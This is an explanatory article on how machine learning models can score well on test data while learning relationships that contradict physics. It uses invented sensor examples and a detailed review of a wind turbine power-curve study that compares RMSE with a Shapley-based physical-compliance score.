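# Why a model can fit test data well yet learn relationships that contradict physics

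## What test error measures and what it leaves open

Machine learning models now make many of the predictions in fields with well-established physical laws. Engineers use them to estimate a wind turbine's output from the weather, hydrologists to forecast the flow of a river, and chemists to compute the forces between atoms. Many of these models contain no physics. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match a collection of recorded examples, and it will use any pattern that improves the match. The resulting model can predict new examples accurately through relationships that known laws rule out, such as a room getting colder when somebody turns up the heating. How much this matters depends on what the accuracy figure measures and what people want from the model.

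### How a model gets its score

Developers usually split their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to compare candidate models and settings, such as the size of a network, and set the test set aside until the end. The test-set error is the average size of the model's mistakes on the test set. The separation is necessary because a model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples. In *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*, Letzgus and Müller (2023) had two years of records from four turbines. They trained on one year, tested on the other, and held back a random fifth of the training year for validation.

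A common way to average the mistakes is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. For n test points with measured values yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ,

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ].

The square root returns the result to the units of the predicted quantity, so a model that predicts a turbine's power has an RMSE in kilowatts. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of 10 kW adds as much to the sum as a hundred errors of 1 kW. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, explains that this weighting is right when the errors are independent and normally distributed, because the model with the lowest RMSE is then also the most likely one given the data, other things being equal. For other error distributions, other measures do better.

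*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes the empirical error, the average error over the test points, from the expected error, the average over the whole population those points came from. The empirical error is a fair estimate of the expected error if the test data played no part in building the model, the points are independent samples from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a kind of contract about the model's average performance on future data from the training distribution.

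Test error is an average over the test data, so conditions that seldom occur in those data hardly affect it, and conditions outside them don't affect it at all. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which people use it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines the two main types: covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and output stays the same, and semantic shift, in which that relation changes.

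### A turbine with two wind sensors

A small invented example shows how little the score can reveal. Suppose that a turbine's power is

y = 2x₁ + e,

where x₁ is the wind speed and e is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. (Real turbines do not follow a straight line, but a straight line keeps the arithmetic short.) A first sensor reads x₁ exactly. A second reads x₂ = x₁ + n, where n is a small independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Model A predicts 2x₁. Model B predicts 3x₁ − x₂.

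Model A's error is e, so its RMSE is 1.000. The second reading is x₁ + n, so model B predicts 3x₁ − (x₁ + n) = 2x₁ − n, and its error is e + n. Because e and n are independent, their variances add to 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, which gives model B an RMSE of about 1.005, half a percent higher than model A's.

A test set of ordinary size may not even rank the two models correctly. At each point, B's squared error exceeds A's by (e + n)² − e² = 2en + n², which has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.2. Summed over 100 points, the difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. B has the lower test error whenever this sum is below zero, which is half a standard deviation below the mean. That happens on about three in ten test sets. With 1,000 points, B still has the lower error about one time in seventeen.

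Ordinary fitting can easily produce a model like B. When both coefficients are fitted by ordinary least squares to 100 training points, the second sensor's coefficient varies around its true value of zero with a standard deviation of about 1. In about one fit in six, the coefficient is at or below −1, its value in B.

The two models have learned different strategies, where a strategy is how a model's prediction changes with each input. In model B, a higher reading on the second sensor lowers the predicted power. Physically, a sensor's reading cannot lower the power while the wind stays the same. Letzgus (2022), in *XAI for transparent wind turbine power curve models*, uses the term physical compliance for the degree to which a strategy agrees with known physical laws. Model A complies here and model B does not, though any such verdict depends on the test used.

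If the second sensor develops a fault and reads 5 too high, Model A is unaffected. Model B predicts 2x₁ − n − 5, so its predictions are 5 too low and its RMSE rises from 1.005 to 5.1. This is a covariate shift, because power still depends on wind in the same way. Physical compliance would not help with a semantic shift, such as ice on the blades cutting the output to 1.5x₁, because both models would then predict too much power.

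A test can reveal the fault in B only if the two sensors give different readings, because the models' predictions differ by exactly x₂ − x₁. When the wind itself picks up by 1, both sensors rise together and both models correctly add 2. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) generalizes this by measuring the smallest intervention on which two candidate models disagree. For A and B, changing only the second reading by 1 is enough to separate the predictions by as much as the noise.

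### What decides when the data do not

Models A and B are two of many models of the form (2 + c)x₁ − c·x₂, all of which have an RMSE of √(1 + 0.01c²). At c = 3 the RMSE is only 1.044, although the prediction falls by 3 for every extra unit on the second sensor. This is underspecification, where many different strategies fit the available data equally well, or so nearly that the score gives no practical reason to prefer one. Near-duplicate inputs are common in practice. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of genetic risk scores, where many of the input genetic variants almost always occur together.

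Duplicates are only one cause. The same paper uses a standard epidemic model in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early counts equally well. But the model predicts that 30% of the population will be ill at the peak in the first case, and under 5% in the second.

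*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails under other conditions. An example is telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons by where the shape sits in the frame. Some shortcuts come from underspecification, and others arise because the data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Using the marks improved the network's score, so more photographs of the same kind would not have fixed the problem. More data does help in the two-sensor example, though slowly.

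When several strategies fit the data, the learning method determines which one the model learns. A method's inductive bias is the kind of relationship it tends to learn in that situation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) derive the idea from a theorem that no learning method beats another on average if any function could have produced the data. Every method therefore does better on some functions than on others, and it tends to learn those from limited data. A network's architecture contributes to its bias. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) found with forecasts of share-price volatility that the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's numbers, also contributes.

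The turbine example also shows this effect. Many methods add a small penalty on the squared coefficients. Among models whose two coefficients sum to 2, the penalty is smallest when both equal 1, which gives a model C that predicts x₁ + x₂. An engineer might well approve of C, since averaging two equally good instruments is sound practice. C has the same RMSE as B but responds to the second sensor in the opposite direction.

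| Model | RMSE in normal use | Change in prediction when the wind rises by 1 | Change when only the second reading rises by 1 | Average error when the second sensor reads 5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2x₁ | 1.000 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 3x₁ − x₂ | 1.005 | +2 | −1 | −5 |
| C: x₁ + x₂ | 1.005 | +2 | +1 | +5 |

### Three faults that are easy to confuse

Test-set error measures how far a model's predictions are from the measured values under the conditions of the test. It is a poor guide to whether the model's physics is right, because a model can predict well with wrong physics or miss with correct physics. Model A's physics is exactly right, but its predictions typically miss by about 1 because of the noise.

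In normal use, B's outputs are nearly as good as A's, but B responds wrongly when a person or a sensor fault changes one input. Anyone who uses a model to answer "what if" questions needs that response to be right, and a low RMSE does not guarantee it.

A model can also produce right outputs from a wrong internal account. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that produce the same image of a skull, one found by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other trained conventionally. The inputs are positions in the image, so the picture shows the output for every possible input, and the two networks cannot be told apart by their outputs. Their internal representations were very different, however. The conventionally trained network had split single concepts into disconnected pieces, which the paper calls a fractured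 representation.

A turbine equivalent would be a model D that stores the rule 2x₁ twice, once for winds below 8 and once for winds above, so its predictions match model A's everywhere. If the owner then fits better blades, the true relation becomes 2.2x₁. An engineer might retrain both models on a calm month with no wind above 8. Model A's single coefficient would move to 2.2 and be right in all winds. In model D, only the low-wind copy would change, leaving the high-wind copy at 2x₁, which is now wrong. This difference doesn't matter to someone who wants predictions from D without changing it, but it matters to anyone who plans to adapt the model or draw an explanation from it.

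### Four kinds of test

Researchers look for wrong responses and wrong internal accounts in four main ways.

- They compare attributions, the shares of a prediction assigned to each input (Shapley values are one way to compute them), with those of a physics-based baseline, a simple model built from known laws.
- They intervene on an input, changing it on purpose and checking whether the prediction moves as physics requires.
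- They check an exact law, as *Learning Under Laws* (2025) does by tracking how far the total mass or energy in a simulation drifts from its starting value.
- They retrain the model on a small new task, as Vafa and colleagues did when they gave a model that predicted orbits a few examples of gravitational force and examined the law of gravity its answers implied.

None of the four can replace another. Moving the second reading exposes model B immediately, but only retraining would distinguish D from A. Exact laws need no baseline and leave little room for dispute, but a model can satisfy one and still get the motion wrong. A simulated pendulum that hangs motionless in mid-swing, for example, conserves energy perfectly. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that each law a model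 satisfies narrows the set of possible behaviours, but unless the laws together determine the motion completely, that set can still contain behaviours far from the true one.

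## Wind turbines: comparing what a model learned with the physics of power output

Wind power is a convenient field for comparing a trained model with a physics-based baseline, because the main law is a short equation and engineers know roughly where it stops applying. Operators use power curve models, which predict a turbine's output from the weather, to forecast production and detect underperforming turbines. Letzgus and Müller trained five kinds of model on records from working turbines. They measured each model's test error and, separately, how closely the relationships it had learned matched the physics.

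### From wind to power

The power that a turbine takes from the wind is

P = ½ρAv³c_p,

where ρ is the density of the air, A is the area the blades sweep, v is the wind speed and c_p is the power coefficient, the fraction of the wind's power that the rotor captures. Wind speed enters as a cube because faster air carries more energy per kilogram, in proportion to v², and also brings more kilograms through the rotor each second, in proportion to v. Doubling the wind speed therefore multiplies the available power by eight. Air density varies much less, and air that is 10% denser carries only 10% more power.

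The power coefficient changes with the wind, which gives a turbine four operating regions. Below the cut-in speed, about 4 m/s for these machines, the wind is too weak to overcome the rotor's inertia and output is zero. Between cut-in and the rated speed, about 12 m/s, the turbine captures as much energy as it can and power climbs steeply. Above the rated speed, the controller turns the blades away from their best angle to keep the generator at its nominal power. In very high winds, typically above 25 m/s, the turbine shuts down for safety.

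Letzgus and Müller's baseline starts from the manufacturer's power curve, which gives output against wind speed under standard conditions. It then makes two corrections from an international standard, IEC 61400-12-1. For air density, it replaces the measured wind speed v with

v_ρ = v(ρ/ρ_mean)^(1/3).

The cube root makes ρ_mean·v_ρ³ equal to ρv³, so wind at the corrected speed and average density carries the same power as the real wind at its actual density. For example, if the average density is 1.20 kg/m³, a wind of 8 m/s at a density of 1.25 kg/m³ has a corrected speed of 8.11 m/s.

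The other correction accounts for gusts, because each record averages ten minutes of varying wind. Turbulence intensity is the standard deviation of the wind speed during those ten minutes divided by its mean. If the wind spends half the time at 7 m/s and half at 9 m/s, the turbulence intensity is 12.5%. The average of the two cubed speeds is 536, compared with 512 for a steady 8 m/s, so a turbine in the cubic region produces about 5% more. Near the rated speed, the effect reverses. If the wind alternates between 10.5 and 13.5 m/s, the turbine loses output in the lulls but cannot exceed its nominal power in the gusts, so its average output is about a sixth lower than in a steady 12 m/s wind.

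The baseline does the same calculation with a bell-shaped spread of wind speeds, averaging a zero-turbulence power curve over that spread. *A parametric model for wind turbine power curves incorporating environmental conditions* (2019) applies this averaging to a 2 MW turbine and finds that it fails around the shutdown speed, because a stopped turbine does not restart as soon as the wind drops back below that speed.

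### The data and the models

The records come from four 2 MW turbines on one site. The energy company EDP has made them public together with readings from a weather mast. Letzgus and Müller removed incomplete records, periods without output and periods when the operator had stopped or throttled a turbine. That left about 50,000 ten-minute records per turbine, half the original number, across the training year and the test year.

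Every model received the same three inputs as the baseline: wind speed, air density and turbulence intensity. If a trained model had a fourth input, it might outperform the baseline just by having more information, and the baseline would have no attribution for that input to compare with the model's.

Two of the five models divide the range of wind speeds into six segments. Piecewise linear regression fits a straight-line relationship within each segment, and piecewise polynomial regression fits a polynomial of up to third degree. The random forest averages 100 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. The small neural network has two layers of three neurons each and 28 adjustable numbers. The large one has layers of 100, 100 and 50 neurons and 15,601 adjustable numbers. Letzgus and Müller trained the forest and both networks ten times each, changing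 only the random initialisation.

### Shapley values

Measuring how much an input contributed to a prediction requires comparing the prediction with a reference point, a set of input values that represents no contribution from any input.

Take the wind's power per square metre of rotor, ½ρv³. Let the reference point be v = 4 m/s and ρ = 1.1 kg/m³, which gives 35.2 watts, and let the actual conditions be v = 8 and ρ = 1.25, which give 320.0 watts. The difference to share out is 284.8 watts. Changing the inputs one at a time does share it out, but the result depends on which input changes first:

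| Order of change | Share of wind speed | Share of density |
|---|---|---|
| Wind first, then density | 281.6 − 35.2 = 246.4 | 320.0 − 281.6 = 38.4 |
| Density first, then wind | 320.0 − 40.0 = 280.0 | 40.0 − 35.2 = 4.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 263.2 | 21.6 |

The Shapley value is the average over all the orders. The two shares, 263.2 and 21.6, add up to 284.8, so nothing is left over. For N inputs the formula is

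Rᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|!(N − |S| − 1)!/N! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. f(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the other inputs have their reference values. The factor in front is the fraction of orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, change before i does. With three inputs, there are six orders, and the calculation needs eight runs of the model.

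Suppose that a trained model ignores density and predicts 0.6v³, which is correct for air at 1.2 kg/m³. Its prediction of 307.2 watts is only 4% too low, which is hard to notice among the errors that gusts and imperfect sensors cause. The omission is much clearer in the attributions, where wind speed gets 268.8 and density gets zero instead of the 21.6 that the physics gives.

The study judges strategies using the lowest value of each input in the training data as the reference point. Attributions then start from roughly zero output, so an engineer can plot them against wind speed like an ordinary power curve.

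### From attributions to one score

Letzgus and Müller compute the three attributions for a trained model and for the baseline at each of a large set of data points. For each input, they then correlate the trained model's attributions with the baseline's across all the points. The overall score is a weighted sum of the three results:

R²_phys = 0.80·R²_wind + 0.15·R²_density + 0.05·R²_turbulence.

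For the large network on turbine A, the three averages are 1.00, 0.51 and 0.34, so the weighted score is 0.80 + 0.077 + 0.017 = 0.89.

That score looks better than it is. Every kind of trained model scored 1.00 for wind speed on every turbine, so in practice weighted scores start at 0.80. Even a model that ignored both density and turbulence would get 0.80, if a missing correlation counts as zero. An appendix table in the study weights the three inputs equally, and the same network scores 0.62 there. A score of 0.90 is therefore mediocre on the weighted scale, though it would be good on the equally weighted one.

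Letzgus and Müller concede that the weights might look somewhat arbitrary but say the findings do not depend on them. The appendix figures support this, since on each turbine the five kinds of model rank in the same order under either weighting, apart from ties.

Because the score is a correlation, it does not depend on the size of an effect. A model whose density effect was half the baseline's at every point would still score 1.00 for density. Letzgus and Müller wanted this because they meant to compare the structure of the strategies, not the amounts. If the score is a plain squared correlation, as the notation suggests, it does not depend on the sign either, so a model in which denser air lowered the output in the same pattern would also score 1.00. Someone therefore has to look at the plotted attributions, as Letzgus and Müller did.

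### What the models learned from a full year

All five kinds of trained model have a lower mean RMSE over the four turbines than the baseline. The mean is 43.8 kW for the baseline, 33.6 kW for the large network, and between 34.5 and 36.6 kW for the other four trained models. The trained models therefore differ by at most 3 kW, or 0.15% of a turbine's nominal power.

The models' strategies differed far more, with weighted scores from 0.87 to 0.98. Letzgus and Müller describe the top of this range as almost textbook physics and the bottom as a failure in most aspects. Excluding the 0.80 for wind speed, the worst model earned about a third of the remaining 0.20 and the best about nine-tenths.

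Each cell in the next table gives the RMSE in kilowatts, followed by the equally weighted score. The scores separate the models more clearly than the errors do.

| Model | Turbine A | Turbine B | Turbine C | Turbine D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| Piecewise linear | 37.5 / 0.84 | 34.7 / 0.91 | 35.0 / 0.91 | 39.4 / 0.89 |
| Random forest | 36.7 / 0.67 | 34.2 / 0.86 | 34.5 / 0.77 | 36.7 / 0.87 |
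| Piecewise polynomial | 35.9 / 0.62 | 34.2 / 0.90 | 34.3 / 0.82 | 37.0 / 0.80 |
| Small network | 35.7 / 0.75 | 32.9 / 0.90 | 32.8 / 0.88 | 36.5 / 0.77 |
| Large network | 34.5 / 0.62 | 32.7 / 0.91 | 31.8 / 0.87 | 35.5 / 0.82 |

(The study prints 0.86 for the large network on turbine D, but the three figures behind that entry average 0.82.)

On turbines B and C, choosing a model by test error alone would also have selected one that agrees well with the physics. The large network has the lowest error on B and ties for the highest physics score. On C, the two networks have the lowest errors, and only piecewise linear regression has a higher physics score.

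On turbine A, the same rule again selects the large network, but this time its physics score ties for the lowest. Piecewise linear regression has by far the best physics score, despite having the highest error of the trained models. The conflict is milder on turbine D. Piecewise linear regression again has the highest error and the best physics score, while the small network has the second-lowest error and the worst physics score.

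The effect of turbulence was the hardest to learn. Letzgus and Müller give average correlations of 0.82 for density and 0.56 for turbulence. The rows of their table average 0.78 and 0.68 instead, but turbulence has the lowest average either way. A likely reason is that its effect is small and changes direction between low winds and the rated speed, so a model gains little accuracy by learning it correctly.

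Ten small networks trained on identical records of turbine A, but with different random initialisations, had test errors with a standard deviation of only 0.54 kW, while their equally weighted scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.87. This is underspecification in real data, and an engineer who trains one network and checks only its RMSE cannot tell which of these strategies it learned. The large network was more consistent on turbine A, with scores between 0.57 and 0.67.

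In the earlier study of two turbines, Letzgus found scores from 0.47 to 0.95, concluded that test-set RMSE "is not a good indicator for physical compliance", and recommended moderately sized networks over large ones. The four-turbine results support the conclusion about RMSE better than the advice about size, because on turbines B and D the large network scores slightly higher on average than the small one.

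### Faults in the baseline

All of these scores use the baseline as the standard of good physics, although it predicts worse than every trained model in the table. A model that corrects a fault in the baseline departs from the baseline's attributions and can score lower as a result. The baseline had the most room for improvement on turbine A, where the large network's error was more than a third lower, compared with 12% lower on turbine B. R²_phys alone can't show whether the network scored low on turbine A because it learned something unphysical or because it learned something true about the turbine that the baseline leaves out.

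Part of the baseline's error comes from the manufacturer's curve. In the earlier study, Letzgus built the curve from the training records, and the baseline's RMSE on turbine A was 43.6 kW, about 10 kW lower than with the manufacturer's curve. The error in the manufacturer's curve hardly affects the scores, because the trained models all matched the baseline on wind speed. The scores differ because of density and turbulence, so the quality of the baseline's corrections for those two factors matters more.

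Both corrections have known weaknesses. *The Power Curve Working Group's assessment of wind turbine power performance prediction* (Lee, Stuart and colleagues, 2020) pooled 55 turbine performance tests from nine organisations. It started from a power curve with the density correction and tested four further corrections, including the standard's turbulence correction. On 14 data sets all four reduced the error, and on seven all four increased it.

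Lee and colleagues also consider the density correction oversimplified because it assumes that density stays constant during each ten-minute period. They cite work in which statistical models predicted better with density as a separate input than with wind speed corrected for density. The trained models in Letzgus and Müller's study use density as a separate input, so some of their departures from the baseline may be improvements.

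The turbulence correction is less reliable. It covers only the effect of averaging over ten minutes and leaves out how gusts act on the rotor. Vratsinis, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of inflow conditions and turbine placement*, cite evidence that it can correct too much as well as too little. They add that the standard's methods were designed mainly for isolated turbines. In their data from more than 40 offshore turbines, turbulence affected output differently in the wake of other turbines than in the front row, particularly at lower wind speeds.

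Letzgus and Müller also report a small error in the baseline's turbulence correction, which they noticed after the article was published. In a note in their code repository, *XAI4WindPowerCurves* (account name sltzgs), they write that all the reported observations remain valid but the numbers change slightly. The trained models are also public, as *models_XAI4WindPowerCurves* (2025), so anyone can check this. Until someone does, the turbulence scores deserve the least trust of the three. They make up 5% of the weighted score but a third of the equally weighted one.

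Letzgus and Müller acknowledge that the measure penalises improvements on the baseline. They say nobody should maximise R²_phys above all else, and they use it to avoid models with a poor correlation, which they consider a sign of a clear violation of known principles. Using a correlation also reduces the problem. The trained models that agreed best with the baseline gave density and turbulence larger effects than the baseline did, and this difference, which more advanced simulations also suggest, did not lower their scores. They also report that models with higher scores made smaller errors in a separate experiment with short training periods.

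The reply is convincing for density. Denser air is known to carry more power, so a model with a density correlation of 0.38, like the piecewise polynomial on turbine A, has probably got something wrong. The reply is less convincing for turbulence, where a low score may reflect faults in the baseline as much as faults in the model.

### Faults in the attributions

Shapley values for the same model can differ greatly, depending on how researchers decide what the model should receive in place of a "missing" input. Defenders of Shapley values usually argue that no other method satisfies four conditions at once, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that this uniqueness means little in practice because each way of replacing missing inputs produces its own Shapley values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026)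 lists the four conditions as efficiency (the shares add up to the whole difference), symmetry, additivity and uninformativeness (an input that never changes the output gets zero).

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that every attribution method makes assumptions. They describe three ways to fill in a missing input. The single-reference method uses one fixed value. The interventional method averages over many values drawn from a reference distribution, such as the training data. The conditional method averages only over values that are plausible given the known inputs. Letzgus and Müller use a single reference, which Sundararajan and Najmi also recommend.

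The result then depends on the reference. In the worked example, raising the reference density from 1.1 to 1.3 kg/m³ changes density's share from +21.6 to −7.2 watts, because air at 1.25 kg/m³ is now less dense than the reference. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a reference of all zeros can give counterintuitive results when zero has no particular meaning. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses the model's average output as its starting point for a similar reason. For wind speed, at least, the lowest value has a clear meaning, because a turbine produces almost no power at that speed.

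Letzgus and Müller also tested reference points against a known power loss. They added an artificial misalignment of up to 15 degrees between rotor and wind to the records and multiplied the output by the cube of the angle's cosine, a loss of about 10% at 15 degrees. Attributions relative to the lowest values or to the averages did not recover the true loss. A reference with zero misalignment and with the density and turbulence typical of the current wind speed came much closer. The reference point behind R²_phys can therefore give the wrong size for an effect. This error would be serious if the score compared kilowatts, but it affects a correlation less.

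Another objection is that the calculation can feed the model weather that never occurs. It changes some inputs while leaving others at their reference values, which can combine a winter gale with the thin air of the hottest day of the year. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the interventional version isolates the model's response to an input but frequently creates such combinations, which can mislead when inputs are strongly correlated. The single-reference version has the same weakness. A trained network has learned nothing about weather absent from its training data, so it could lose points for behaviour that would never affect a forecast.

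The conditional version avoids impossible inputs, but it works poorly for checking physics, as the earlier models A (2x₁) and B (3x₁ − x₂, which responds wrongly to the second wind sensor) show. Suppose both sensors read 10 when the average wind is 8. With a single reference of 8 for both sensors, the attributions are 4 and 0 for model A, and 6 and −2 for model B, so the negative value reveals model B's fault. In the conditional version, knowing either reading almost determines the other, and both models get attributions of about 2 and 2. This hides model B's fault and gives half the credit to model A's second sensor, which that model doesn't use. The two models differ only when the readings are unequal, so this kind of test needs some impossible inputs, and a low score is a reason to check which weather conditions produce the disagreement.

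*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) makes the harshest recent criticism of Shapley values. In one example, a model has two inputs that can each be 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ is 0, the output is −0.5 when x₂ is 0 and 1.5 when x₂ is 1. When both inputs are 1, x₁ alone determines the output, yet its Shapley value, computed from averages over all inputs, is zero. The average output is 0.75. Fixing x₁ first raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing x₂ first raises it to 1.25, and then fixing x₁ lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and loss cancel, so the Shapley values attribute the entire difference between the output and the average to x₂.

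Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples with smooth models and want researchers to reassess the most important conclusions drawn with SHAP, the popular software for estimating Shapley values.

The exact cancellation comes from the averaging, which Letzgus and Müller do not use, but the oddity remains with a single reference. With both reference values at 0, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 1. Whether this is an error depends on what one wants to know, because x₂ is irrelevant once x₁ is 1 but can make a large difference on the way from the reference to the actual point. Comparing two models also weakens the criticism, because the same oddity affects both sets of attributions. A trained model that responded exactly like the baseline would get the same attributions as the baseline.

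In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), the same critics, propose redefining Shapley values rather than abandoning them. In the version Létoffé and colleagues describe, a set of inputs is assigned 1 if fixing those inputs guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ then has a Shapley value of 1 and x₂ has a value of 0. When Létoffé and colleagues compared the two methods on eleven data sets, the rankings of the most important inputs mostly had little in common.

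The new definition would not help compare a learned power curve with ½ρv³. It identifies the inputs that are enough to determine a prediction, but its scores have no physical unit and are never negative, so they could not show whether a model adds or subtracts 20 watts when the air becomes denser.

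## Wind turbines: does physical compliance predict error under new conditions?

A low R²_phys would matter little to a turbine's operator if models with odd strategies kept predicting accurately. Letzgus's study of two turbines left open whether such strategies do serious harm in practice. Letzgus and Müller then tested whether physical compliance predicts the size of a model's errors in weather its training data did not cover.

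### Two weeks of training, a year of testing

To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers shortened the training period but tested every model on a whole later year. For example, a model trained on only two weeks in July must predict output in winter gales and cold, dense air. The training periods lasted half a month, 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 months. For each length, they trained 12 models of each type, spreading the periods evenly over the training year, so periods longer than a month partly overlapped. They held back a random 20% of each period's records for validation. About 91% of the models beat the physics-based baseline on those validation records, and the researchers kept only these.

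Many of the models trained on less than six months of data did badly over the test year despite promising validation errors. The models consistently beat the baseline only when trained on six months or more. But some models trained on two weeks of data also beat it, so two weeks can be enough if the data contain a representative mix of weather and the developer can tell which models to keep.

For training periods of up to three months, Letzgus and Müller compared how well validation error and R²_phys predicted test error. Validation error had a correlation of only 0.26 with test error. R²_phys had a correlation of −0.63, meaning that models closer to the baseline's physics tended to have lower test errors. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in test error that each measure accounts for in a straight-line fit, about 7% for validation error and 40% for R²_phys. The separate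 physics scores had correlations with test error of −0.84 for wind speed, −0.61 for density and −0.26 for turbulence.

Wind speed matters most here, even though every model trained on a full year of data scored 1.00 for it. This is probably because a short training period can leave out part of the power curve. Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* that models built from decision trees cannot extrapolate beyond the range of their training data. A random forest trained only on winds up to 9 m/s predicts about the same output at 12 m/s as at 9, although the real output is far higher. Its wind speed attributions level off at the same point, so they correlate less well with the baseline's. The gap in the training data therefore causes both the low score and the large test error.

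### Why validation error was a weak guide

Wind and weather change little in ten minutes, so a random split puts near-copies of the validation records into the training set. If 20% of the records are held back at random, there is a 96% chance that at least one of a validation record's two immediate neighbours is in the training set, provided that data cleaning removed neither.

The turbine's deviations from its normal output also persist from one record to the next. Suppose dirt on the blades reduces output by 40 kW during a week of unusually thin air. A flexible model may attribute the whole loss to the thin air. This false rule fits validation records from the same week but not records from the next year.

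In *The temporal overfitting problem with applications in wind power curve modeling*, Prakash, Tuo and Ding (2020) describe how a wind company gave them a turbine's records for 2015 and asked for predictions for the first half of 2016. The company used binning, which divides wind speeds into narrow intervals and predicts the average power recorded in each. A more flexible model had an RMSE 30% lower than binning's in random five-fold cross-validation on the 2015 data, but 5% higher than binning's on the 2016 data.

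The leak between neighbouring records sometimes distorts the error estimate less. Khan and colleagues forecast the output of a solar plant in Porto a day ahead and validated the same model in four ways. Shuffled validation gave an error of 11.02% of the plant's capacity, while three methods that kept the records in time order or kept whole days together gave 11.61% to 11.69%. Shuffling therefore made the error look about 6% smaller than it was.

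With two weeks of training data, the bigger problem is probably that the validation records come from the same two weeks, so even a careful split would contain no other season. Prakash and colleagues saw the effect of season when they trained models on five to seven months of data from 30 turbines. Standard methods did much worse in the months that followed than they did a year later, in the same season as the training data.

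The 0.26 correlation may also understate how useful validation error can be. It pools models from different periods. In a calm fortnight, errors in kilowatts are small because the turbine produces little power, but the data contain no strong winds for a model to learn from. Validation error could therefore rank models from one fortnight fairly well and still correlate poorly with test error across all the fortnights. Discarding the models that did worse than the baseline on validation also narrows the range of validation errors, which tends to lower the correlation.

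A better validation split would have been a stronger baseline for R²_phys. Prakash and colleagues chose a model's inputs and settings using separate blocks of time instead of random records. For a model that averages the most similar past records, this cut the error in the following year by 18% on one turbine, but by under 2% on another.

### What the −0.63 shows

Longer training raised R²_phys on average and lowered the test error, so the two would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated.

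An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half the models have short training periods, with an average test error of 60 kW and an average score of 0.85, and the other half have longer ones, with averages of 40 kW and 0.95. Within each half, error and score are unrelated, with standard deviations of 10 kW and 0.05. The correlation between error and score across all the models is then −0.5, even though the score is useless for choosing between two models with equally long training.

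Letzgus and Müller restricted the comparison to periods of up to three months, but the longest period is still six times the shortest. They also sorted the models into three bands by validation error and compared test errors within each band. Models whose strategies were more physical (higher R²_phys) generalised better.

This is good evidence that R²_phys adds information beyond validation error, but it doesn't show that R²_phys adds information beyond training length, because a two-week model and a three-month model can fall into the same band. The three-month model would probably have the higher score and the lower test error, but its developer would already prefer it because its training data cover more weather. Comparing models trained on the same weeks would show whether the score adds anything beyond training length, but Letzgus and Müller do not report such a comparison.

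The choice of weather data for computing the attributions also matters. The paper recommends a representative data set. According to the notes in the sltzgs code repository, the attributions of the published models, which were trained on a full year of data, come from validation points. If the scores in the short-training experiment used weather from the whole year, R²_phys had an advantage that the validation error lacked. That would be legitimate, because the score needs only weather records and no measured output. But an engineer with a year of weather records could also run the model and the baseline on them and compare their predictions. This simpler check might work as well as comparing Shapley values. If the scores used only the weather of each short period, the −0.63 is more impressive.

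The experiment also has fewer independent trials than its several hundred models, because the four turbines stand on one site and share the same weather, and a year contains only four three-month periods that do not overlap. All the results come from one training year and one test year. They cannot show whether the link holds in another climate, on mountainous terrain, for another type of turbine or after years of wear. Letzgus and Müller call for tests on more data and over longer periods.

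### Choosing a model for turbine A

Letzgus and Müller then used R²_phys to choose a model for turbine A, where the trained models departed furthest from the baseline. These models were trained on a full year of data. Choosing by lowest test error gives one of the large networks, with an RMSE of 34.36 kW and an R²_phys of 0.898.

They would reject this network because they think the short-training experiment shows the benefits of scores above 0.95. The experiment supports that threshold less well for models trained on a full year of data. Its strongest correlation was for wind speed, which all of these models already capture, so the 0.898 reflects only density and turbulence. The correlation of −0.61 for density is still concerning, but a network trained on data from every season is less likely to encounter unfamiliar air densities.

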